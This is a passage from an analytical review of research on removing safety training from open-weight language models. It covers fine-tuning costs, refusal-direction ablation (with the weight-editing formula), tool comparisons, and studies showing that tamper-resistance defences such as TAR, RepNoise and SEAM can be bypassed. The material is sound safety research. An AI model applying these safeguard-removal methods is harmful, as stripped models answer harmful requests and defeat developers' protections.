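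Two raters working for Yang and colleagues classed 76% of one modified model's answers as extremely harmful. They were judging how bad the text was, which doesn't establish whether it would help anyone commit a crime. Test questions alone can't show whether instructions work, so someone with the right expertise has to check them or try them.

The prices also don't indicate what a beginner would spend, because the experimenters were specialists who knew which tools to use. Gade and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues withheld their modified models, training data and details of their methods to prevent misuse. That was reasonable, but it means readers have to take the two most quoted prices largely on trust.

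The models are also a narrow sample. They came out in 2023 and 2024, none had more than 70 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests but not to resist fine-tuning. The cost of removing their safety training cannot be used to estimate the cost for a model with protections against fine-tuning.

### Why the price fell

According to Volkov, removing safety training from models with MMLU scores similar to Llama 3 8B's took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov attributes the fall to better algorithms.

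The first of these figures is extrapolated from Alpaca, a project that fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model in 24 GPU-hours. Scaling that time up to the 65-billion-parameter version gives about 223 GPU-hours. But Alpaca trained the model to follow instructions and did not remove any refusals, and the original LLaMA had no safety training to remove. Both the model and the project date from 2023, not 2022. The second figure is based on private communication with the team behind the 13-billion-parameter experiment.

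If one accepts the 223-hour starting point anyway, the time fell to five minutes, a reduction by a factor of about 2,700. Volkov does not break this reduction down, but the published numbers are enough to do so roughly.

| Source of the saving | Approximate factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model of equal ability | 8 | 65 billion parameters down to 8 billion |
| Fewer examples | 3 to 10 | 52,000 in Alpaca, down to 18,000 or 5,000 |
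| Better scheduling of work on the chip | 8 | Volkov's estimate |
| Everything else | 4 to 14 | What remains of the 2,700 |

The first row follows from the rule that compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Volkov points out that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 all score about 68% on MMLU. Developers, not attackers, produced this saving by finding ways to get the same ability from a smaller model, and it benefits everyone who modifies such a model.

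Most of the last row presumably comes from further software improvements, including adapters and faster code for training them. If all of it does, software accounts for a factor of 30 to 110, more than either of the other causes. This division is crude, because the projects may have made different numbers of passes through their examples, and Alpaca's 24 hours may already include some of the savings that the table counts separately.

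Cheaper GPU time does not explain any of the fall in cost. Gade and colleagues paid or assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour in 2023, while Volkov's price for the 45-minute run in 2024 implies a rate of up to $3.33.

The cost of modifying a 70-billion-parameter model fell from $200 in Lermen and colleagues' experiment to $2.50 in Volkov's. Model size cannot explain the drop because it was the same in both experiments. The number of examples probably cannot either, since Volkov may have used the same 5,000. The remaining explanations are software and differences in what the two budgets covered. Without a run time for the earlier experiment, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

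In late 2023, two teams reported within weeks of each other that they had removed the refusals from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Gade and colleagues used up to 133 GPU-hours, and Yang and colleagues used at most one. The most obvious difference is the number of training examples, which was about 18,000 for Gade and colleagues and 100 for Yang and colleagues. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the shorter run would have cost at most $1.50.

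Removal for a dollar or two was therefore already possible in 2023, at least on models of that size. Volkov's five minutes on Llama 3 8B is about a twelvefold improvement on the run by Yang and colleagues, with some of the gain due to the smaller model. That is substantial for nine months, but much less than the reduction calculated from a starting point of hundreds of hours. The later work clearly extended removal to larger models, making it possible on a 70-billion-parameter model in less than an hour with one rented processor.

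### Volkov's forecast and the single-prompt method

Volkov concluded in July 2024 that it should be possible to cut costs by a further two to ten times in 2025, which would bring the price for the 70-billion-parameter model to between $0.25 and $1.25. Volkov based this forecast on the newer methods in the same paper. One trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters than a LoRA adapter, and refusal-direction ablation trains none.

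A fair test of the forecast would repeat the removal on the same model, reach the same attack success rate and record the cost. Comparing rental prices alone would not test it, because the original 45-minute run costs from $0.82 to $3.77 at late-2026 rates, depending on the provider. An attacker could meet the forecast's upper figure by choosing the cheapest provider, without any improvement in method.

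Later work has focused on using less data. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers, including Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, presented a method that removes safety training with a single prompt. *GRP-Obliteration* (2026) describes the prompt as unlabelled, meaning that the experimenter supplies a harmful request but no answer for the model to copy. According to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*, the method removed safety training from 15 language models.

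The method is a form of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to make models more helpful and better behaved. The model writes several answers to the same request, and an experimenter can make it more compliant by changing which answers earn a reward (Microsoft, 2026).

A run that starts from one prompt could easily use more chip time than Volkov's, so replacing a hundred examples with one prompt does not cut the computing to a hundredth. By the arithmetic given earlier, reinforcement learning takes about 10N FLOP per token, against 4N for training an adapter on ready-made examples, and each prompt produces several answers that must be scored. The one-prompt result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, which was about the cost of computing.

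The saving is in preparing the training data. Yang and colleagues chose their 100 pairs from more than 23,000 written by other language models, then checked and corrected them by hand. By 2024, the processor time for a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $2.50, so halving it again would save about a dollar. Someone without a ready-made collection would gain more from not having to write one.

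## Experiments that edit the weights without training

Refusal-direction ablation, described earlier, edits a model's weights to remove refusals without training. Since 2024, researchers have tried it on newer and much larger models than those in the fine-tuning experiments, so it provides most of the evidence on whether safety training is getting harder to remove.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. As such a model reads a request, it passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own contribution. The researchers recorded these numbers while each model read 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. If μ is the average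 over the harmful requests and ν the average over the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

r = μ − ν

and r̂ is the same list of numbers scaled to length one. Removing the direction from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. If r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 5), then x′ = (0, 5), so the subtraction sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. In a real model the stream holds thousands of numbers, and the subtraction still removes only one dimension, which helps explain why so much of the model's other behavior survives.

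The same subtraction works on the weights. For every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

This projection prevents each matrix from writing anything along r̂. Editing the weights this way is mathematically equivalent to changing the activations, so a result measured by changing the activations also holds for a permanently edited model.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most of 100 harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This second result rules out the possibility that the averages reflected only the vocabulary of harmful requests, since that alone would hardly make a model refuse a question about yoga. The researchers still caution that the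 direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

The system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, affected how well the edit worked on Llama 2 models but made little difference on Qwen models. On 159 HarmBench requests, the three edited Qwen models had attack success rates of 75% to 84% with or without a system prompt. The three edited Llama 2 models had rates of 61% to 80% without their default system prompt and 4% to 23% with it. Anyone running a model on their own machine can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for open weights. They are still lower than most of the fine-tuning rates, although different judges scored those results.

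Ordinary abilities changed little. In the largest model from each family, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test covers subjects close to those that models refuse, because it asks about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies.

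### Why forward passes are enough

Fine-tuning needs a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change. This method needs only forward passes, which produce the two averages used to find the direction. The formula then gives the new weights. Applying it takes about four operations per weight, or at most 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is as much as the model uses to read two tokens.

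Arditi and colleagues estimated that producing an edited 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 of compute. This limit is higher than the $2.50 Volkov gave for fine-tuning a model of the same size, even though editing takes less work. Both figures are upper limits, so they do not show which method is cheaper. Much of the computing also probably goes into choosing the direction. The averages vary by layer and by position in the text, so the researchers had many candidate directions and tested each on another 64 requests.

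As a rough example, suppose a 70-billion-parameter model yields 400 candidates and each request is 50 tokens long. Reading the 256 requests used to compute the averages takes 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP, or about six seconds on an A100 at its peak rate. Testing every candidate once on 64 requests takes 100 times as much compute, or about ten minutes. That is about a fifth of the ceiling calculated earlier for Volkov's fine-tuning run.

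As with the single-prompt method, the larger saving is in data preparation, because the edit needs harmful requests but no harmful answers for the model to copy.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that a model's refusals depend on more than one direction. If so, a single measurement, which takes little compute, may not find everything that has to be removed. The researchers searched for directions with gradient descent, which is also used in training, instead of subtracting averages. To qualify, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as more of it was added, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

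In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the search found many such directions. Some formed cones of up to five dimensions, meaning that any mixture of the cone's basic directions in positive amounts also controlled refusal. Others worked independently of one another. The researchers counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other undisturbed. A right angle between them was not enough, because removing one direction can change how strongly the model expresses another in later layers.

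Wollschläger and colleagues give strong evidence that refusal has several mechanisms, but they do not show that an attacker has to find them all. Ablating their optimised direction removed refusals about as well as ablating the plain difference of averages, and it did less damage. On TruthfulQA, the largest Qwen model they tested scored 70.8 before any change, 63.3 with the averaged direction removed and 67.9 with the optimised one removed.

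*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates both positions. It divides refusals into 11 groups, including those based on safety, a lack of ability or an unclear request. Each group has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. But when the researchers steered a model along these directions, they got nearly the same trade-off each time between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Ablating one direction, however, left other components of refusal in place. The researchers propose that all refusals share a core of features, while further features shape the style of each kind.

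Other replies suggest that a single direction is enough for practical purposes. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews this literature and cites Wang and colleagues, who could steer safety refusals along one dimension, and Pan and colleagues, who found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, that adjust its effect. Piras and colleagues, however, reported that removing several directions works better than removing one. Young concludes that refusal can have many dimensions inside a model without an attacker having to remove more than one.

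Which side is right makes little difference to the compute required. Finding a single direction takes only the forward passes and the search described above. If there are several, an experimenter can estimate them from the same recorded activations, for example by sorting the harmful requests into clusters and averaging each cluster separately. Removing five directions takes about five times as much arithmetic as removing one, which is still almost nothing. Finding directions by gradient descent takes more compute. The weights stay frozen, so each token takes roughly 4N FLOP, as in training an adapter, and the search also needs example answers.

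The more serious problem is damage to the model, because it can no longer use the removed directions for anything else. If the damage were too great, an attacker could fine-tune the model instead, which does not depend on where refusal is located. The compute needed for a fine-tuning run therefore limits how much a complicated geometry could add to the total. The dispute matters more for defences meant to hide or duplicate the refusal direction, since they only help against methods that rely on finding it.

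### What four tools did to the same kinds of model

Free programs that apply the method soon appeared, and the quality of the results varied between them. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested four of these programs on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One ran on all 16 models and another on only five.

The tools also differed in speed. One that applies a single edit finished in about two minutes and needed less than 8 GB of memory. Another took 30 to 110 minutes because it repeats the edit dozens of times with different settings and keeps the best version. At late-2026 rates for an A100, the single edit cost between $0.04 and $0.17, and the repeated edits cost between $0.55 and $9.22.

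Running a longer search did not reliably preserve the model's abilities. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, changes in score ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81 points, depending on the tool and the model. The gain is about the size of the test's margin of error, so it probably means no change. The loss is more than a quarter of the model's original score. Across three models with full results, two tools that apply a single edit lowered scores by an average of 0.13 and 0.28 points. The search-based tool sometimes did much more damage, though Young cautions that its effect depended heavily on the model.

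The comparison rests on few measurements because only a handful of the 16 models had the required baseline scores. It also counted refusals by searching for telltale phrases. Even so, a loss of 18.81 points is too large to attribute to noise, and it shows that the good scores Arditi and colleagues reported don't hold for every program that uses their idea. An attacker who cares about the model's abilities has to test the result and perhaps try again, which adds to the compute the edit requires.

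### Older and newer releases

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Developers could since have made refusals harder to remove, deliberately or as a side effect of new training methods. The creator of one newer removal method has said that edits based on a refusal direction increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each made up of an older model and one from the same family released 9 to 23 months later. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth had 7 and 4 billion.

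Every model underwent three kinds of direction-based edit and arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), the newer method behind the claim. The small pair also underwent a fourth kind of direction-based edit. ARA uses optimisation to adjust selected weight matrices until harmful requests produce internal outputs like those of harmless ones, without looking for a direction. Each combination of model and method got 100 trials. From these, Young kept the version with the fewest refusals among those whose answers to harmless requests had changed only slightly. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify answers, then classified the selected version's answers to 972 harmful prompts not used in the search.

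The table shows the share of those prompts that each model refused, with the older release before the newer one. The direction-based column averages the separate methods.

| Pair | Unedited | After direction-based edits | After ARA | Best result of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, then 89.9% | 31.3%, then 42.1% | 6.1%, then 40.4% | 3.9%, then 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3%, then 89.3% | 61.4%, then 66.1% | 26.6%, then 0.6% | 26.6%, then 0.6% |
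| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2%, then 84.1% | 21.5%, then 58.3% | 13.3%, then 10.8% | 3.6%, then 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7%, then 73.6% | 14.5%, then 13.2% | 4.9%, then 4.2% | 3.7%, then 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, then 88.5% | 24.8%, then 42.1% | 4.7%, then 18.9% | 4.7%, then 18.0% |

After direction-based edits, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older ones. After ARA, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. The OLMo pair fits the claim well, because direction-based edits worked far worse on the newer model and ARA did not. But in the larger Qwen pair, ARA worked much worse on the newer model.

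Several of these differences may be due to chance in a single search. The ARA search is partly random, and Young ran it only once per model in the four larger pairs. When he repeated all the searches on the small pair with a different random starting point, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. ARA's increase of 14.2 points on the newer small model disappeared. Young allowed for this kind of variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits stood out under both.

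The Gemma result depends on which requests are used. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older model's on Young's own set of 200 requests about malicious code, but 7 points lower on 772 requests from public collections. The newer Qwen and Mistral models already refused more than the older ones before editing, so part of their remaining refusal may reflect a higher starting point.

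The effects of architecture could also be mistaken for better safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores some of the direction the edit removed. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, the newer Gemma model's refusals fell by a further 19.9 points, but its average score on five ability tests dropped by 21.4 points. The newer OLMo model's refusals fell by only a further 7.5 points. The corrected edit still left refusals 57 points higher on the newer OLMo model than on the older one, so rescaling explains little of the gap between them.

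The last column of the table matters more to an attacker than the averages, because an attacker can choose the method that works best on each model. With the best method, removal became harder by 7 to 13 points in three pairs, stayed about the same for Mistral and became much easier for Gemma. Two searches of the same kind could easily differ by as much as the three increases by chance. The increases also depend on the limit of 100 trials. Young tested eight edited models that other people had already published, and one version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for his own best version. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. Average ability scores for these public versions stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

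A direction-based search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes on a single Nvidia H200, a processor with 141 GB of memory, and an ARA search took 81 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, these searches cost about $1.50 and $6.75. A consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory was enough for the two small models. The whole project used 67.5 GPU-hours, including failed attempts. Testing the models took slightly longer than the searches, at 33.8 hours compared with 32.7, which supports the earlier point that checking a modified model can take as much compute as modifying it.

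### Counting keywords or asking a judge

Search-based tools score each trial quickly by counting the answers that contain phrases typical of refusals. Young compared these counts with WildGuard's labels for the same answers and found that, on average, the keyword count did not miss refusals in edited models, contrary to Young's expectation. When the count covered only the first 100 tokens of each answer, as it does during a search, the average difference over 42 edited models was half a percentage point.

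Large errors in both directions partly cancel out in that average. For a single model, the two measures differed by 7 points on average, so a tool could easily select the wrong version. When the phrase search covered the full answer, it gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. Long answers often end with warnings or disclaimers, which a phrase search counts as refusals even if the model has already complied.

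Keyword counting therefore seems to make attacks look less successful than they are here, whereas Souly and colleagues found that phrase searches made them look too successful. The two findings are compatible because phrase searches overrate an attack whose answers are vague or useless but contain no apology, and underrate one whose answers are complete but end with a warning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two measures fell from 0.73 for the unedited models to about 0.4 for the edited ones.

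WildGuard's ratings may also be unreliable. No person checked the answers, and the organisation that made the OLMo models also made WildGuard and used some of the same data for both. A second automatic judge from another developer put the OLMo increase at 32 points instead of 37, so the main result does not depend on WildGuard. For the larger edited models, a separate classifier rated about 75% of the answers without a refusal as harmful.

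### The largest models

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports the biggest test so far, with edits to 24 open-weight models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The researchers work for Cracken AI, a security firm that uses language models for authorised hacking. Their aim was narrower than in the other experiments, because they wanted models for the firm's own use that would help with hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. A successful edit therefore left many refusals in place.

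Researchers applied the same fixed recipe to every model and found no steady relationship between model size and effect. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot with about a trillion parameters, refused 22.8 points less after the edit. Mistral Large, about an eighth of that size, did not change. Results also varied within the Qwen3 family, where refusals fell by 38.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-14B.

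Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the type of safety training the best predictor of how far refusals fall. Refusals fell most in models whose developers had used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They fell by only 5 to 8 points in models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and by less than 1 point in the two Mistral models, whose developer has not disclosed its method. The pattern is shaky because Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the GRPO group, had one of the largest drops of all. Each developer also tends to use one type of safety training throughout, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of other differences between developers.

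The results for Kimi K2 vary greatly with the prompts used. On the company's own prompts, refusals of hacking requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused 44% to 100% of requests in five other categories. On prompts from established public collections, refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. Hadetskyi and colleagues observe that edited models comply most readily with requests that resemble those used to find the direction, which may explain the gap. They detected refusals with a list of phrases, so both sets of figures have the weaknesses described above. On a small sample of MMLU questions, no model's score fell by more than 2.8 points.

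A model that resists one editing recipe may not resist others. Hadetskyi and colleagues classed both Mistral models in their study as resistant, yet acknowledge that other tools can strip refusals from such models, but in every category. In Young's experiments, the best of the four methods cut refusals in Mistral-Small-3.2, a closely related release, from 73.6% to 4.0%. The results probably differ because Young tuned the edit for each model, which Hadetskyi and colleagues deliberately did not do.

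### Whether size makes removal harder or only dearer

Within single model families, Arditi and colleagues found only weak signs that larger models resist the edit better. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 models answered 80% of harmful requests at 7 billion parameters, 61% at 13 billion and 63% at 70 billion. For the Qwen models, the share answered did not decline between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers warned that their findings might not hold for larger or future models. Kimi K2 is the best evidence on that point so far, and an edit of the same kind could still reduce its refusals. Hadetskyi and colleagues also mention publicly available versions of Kimi K2 that refuse only 0% to 20% of requests in any category.

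Large models may still need a broader edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that refusal is spread over more of the network in many recent models, especially mixture-of-experts models, so changing a small part of the network is no longer enough. Changing more of the weights adds very little compute, but finding which changes work takes more attempts.

Larger models need more hardware. Kimi K2's published weights alone take up more than 1.1 terabytes, and the company used a machine with eight H200s, whose combined memory is about the same. The computation is small by comparison, because only 32 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token. If the 125 prompts that Hadetskyi and colleagues used to find its refusal direction averaged 50 tokens, processing them would take 4 × 10^14 FLOP, or just over a second on one A100 at its peak rate.

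The full study of 24 models used about 600 GPU-hours, an average of 25 per model, including the tests and six edit strengths for each model. That average is about three hours on the eight-GPU machine, or $125 at $5 per GPU-hour. Kimi K2 presumably used more, but even ten times the average would have cost $1,250 and taken a little over a day.

No experiment has yet run a search like Young's on a trillion-parameter model and had an independent judge count the remaining refusals. Such a search would take about as much arithmetic as the same search on an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, because the number of active parameters is the same. If it also took 18 minutes, eight processors would use 2.4 GPU-hours, which would cost $12 at the assumed rate. It would probably take longer, because the processors would have to exchange data and would have almost no spare memory. A search that took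 ten times as long would cost $120, but the attacker would need access to an eight-processor server for three hours.

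## How far defences raise the cost

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to make its safety training harder to remove. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defence can at best increase the work required. Researchers usually measure that work by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, where a step is one update of the weights. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refusal training fails within a few steps, while a defence called TAR lasts for hundreds on a model with 8 billion parameters.

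Steps are an awkward unit of compute because a step can process any amount of text. The conversions below assume 30,000 tokens per step, the average in the longest test discussed here (300 million tokens over 10,000 steps). By the 6N rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters for 500 steps takes 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which would take an A100 38 minutes at its peak rate.

### Training against simulated attacks

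In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, reasoning that someone willing to use a large share of the original pretraining compute could train a model without safeguards instead. That leaves a lot of room for a defence to increase the compute an attack needs. If Meta pretrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same 15 trillion tokens as the larger version, a 500-step attack uses about a millionth of the pretraining compute.

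In TAR, the developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which either makes the model refuse or suppresses its knowledge of a dangerous subject. The developer then simulates an attack many times. In each round, they fine-tune the model for 64 steps to undo the safeguard, measure how far the attack got, and adjust the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would achieve less. This second stage also penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text.

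The defence also requires compute from the developer. Suppressing dangerous knowledge took 750 rounds, which would total 48,000 simulated steps if each round ran one full attack, but the researchers used a shortcut to reduce the work.

The choice of what to measure after each simulated attack mattered. When the researchers rewarded weights that left the attacker with large prediction errors, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions worked better, holding back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

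The tests of suppressed knowledge used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous expertise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | Best rival method after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge without TAR, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
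| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3, then 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2, then 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2, then 60.7 |

These are large gains in durability, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 10.6 points on average. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The model's score in a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, a large loss for an 8.6-point reduction in attack success.

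### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They compared such defences to safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. They therefore mostly used attacks that each defence's developers had claimed it could withstand.

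A re-test of TAR repeated three of the original fine-tuning attacks on biosecurity knowledge five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy only to about 45%. For every attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%, close to the score of the model without TAR. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but the random seeds had happened to favour the defender.

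RepNoise failed in a similar way. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the most harmful of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an unprotected one in two of the three settings they tried.

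Some of the protection was accidental. TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which often ruined the rest of the run. Small changes to the attack avoided this instability, and the attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their training objective so that the defence would not work only at the start of an attack, but the re-test suggests that they did not fully succeed.

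The knowledge was also still in the model. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when testers asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies. This attack required no training. A later version fixed the weakness but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning that version on text unrelated to the suppressed subject restored most of its accuracy, which would be hard to explain if TAR had erased the knowledge.

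Averages over many attacks can hide a defence's failures. The original TAR paper averaged results over 28 attacks on biosecurity knowledge, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one success and can use the model from the best run.

According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues at first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. In the current version of their paper, they claim hundreds. Even 5,000 steps would cost little. At 30,000 tokens per step, they take 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP on this model, or 6.4 hours on an A100 at its peak rate. Renting the A100 for that long, whether for one run of 5,000 steps or five runs of 1,000, costs between $7 and $32 at the late-2026 rates given earlier.

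### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

The re-tests covered two defences. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same set of attacks on many models. They tested 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, including one trained with TAR.

Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Two more applied the same methods to harmful data, and another used harmful data in several languages. Three used jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a prompt trick that the model is trained to follow. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activity while it was answering, without changing its weights.

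Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 using Souly and colleagues' judge.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning with conflicting instructions was usually the most effective attack, averaging 0.84, but full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. An attacker could therefore use LoRA, which needs less memory than full fine-tuning, with almost no loss of effectiveness.

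Small models sometimes had lower harmfulness scores because their answers were vaguer and less convincing. The smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, although they refused at nearly the same rate. Ordinary post-training did not reliably make models more resistant to tampering. After tampering, post-trained Qwen models were slightly less harmful than the corresponding base models, while post-trained Llama models were slightly more harmful.

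Of the five defended versions, only the TAR version clearly lowered the worst-case score, from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%. A developer would be unlikely to release a model with such a large drop in performance.

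Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, while average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

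Defences did better against weak attacks. When the attacker could take at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, no version of the two defences in this comparison kept the score below 0.82. A defence like Booster could still protect a company that fine-tunes a model on customer data containing a few harmful examples.

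TamperBench measures what an attacker can achieve with 40 attempts but does not record how many attempts the first success took, so it gives an upper limit on the price. If each attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model took five minutes on an A100, as in Volkov's experiment, 40 attempts would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost between $4 and $17. Making 40 attempts at each of the nine kinds of tampering would take 30 hours and cost between $33 and $151.

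The 10% limit on capability loss is less strict than it sounds because the researchers measured it on a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers 45% correctly, the limit is a drop of 4.5 points, while chance alone typically moves a score on that many questions by about 2 points. A search that keeps the most harmful of 40 versions may therefore choose one whose true loss exceeds 10%.

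Most of the models were also small, but greater size did not protect two larger models in preliminary tests. With 30 attempts, LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families.

### A cheaper way around fine-tuning defences

Once a defence is in place, an attacker needs only as much compute as the least demanding method that still works. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two fine-tuning defences, TAR and SEAM, against refusal-direction ablation, which needs no training. SEAM arranges the weights so that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages the model's ordinary abilities.

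The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three collections of harmful requests, before and after the weight edit. An automatic classifier judged the answers.

| Collection | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, then 85% | 2%, then 73% | 5%, then 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, then 97% | 0%, then 96% | 4%, then 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, then 97% | 1%, then 93% | 29%, then 33% |

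SEAM gave almost no protection against the edit on two of the three collections. The edit also left the model's abilities largely intact, as its MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%. SEAM is designed to damage a model when an attacker fine-tunes it, and the edit involved no fine-tuning.

The rates overstate what a single edited model would do. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they used separate requests to choose ten versions in advance, those ten achieved an average of 85% of the success rate of all 96. For SEAM, one version chosen this way answered 84% of AdvBench requests but only 8% of HarmBench requests. Someone who wants one reliable model would have to search longer, though each edit takes very little compute.

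TAR seems to resist the edit better, but its results are inconsistent. In a second table in the same paper, the full search succeeds against TAR 68% of the time on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, compared with 62% and 33% in the first. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, the rate was 83% instead of 26%. TAR's apparent advantage may therefore depend heavily on how the experimenters trained and tested it.

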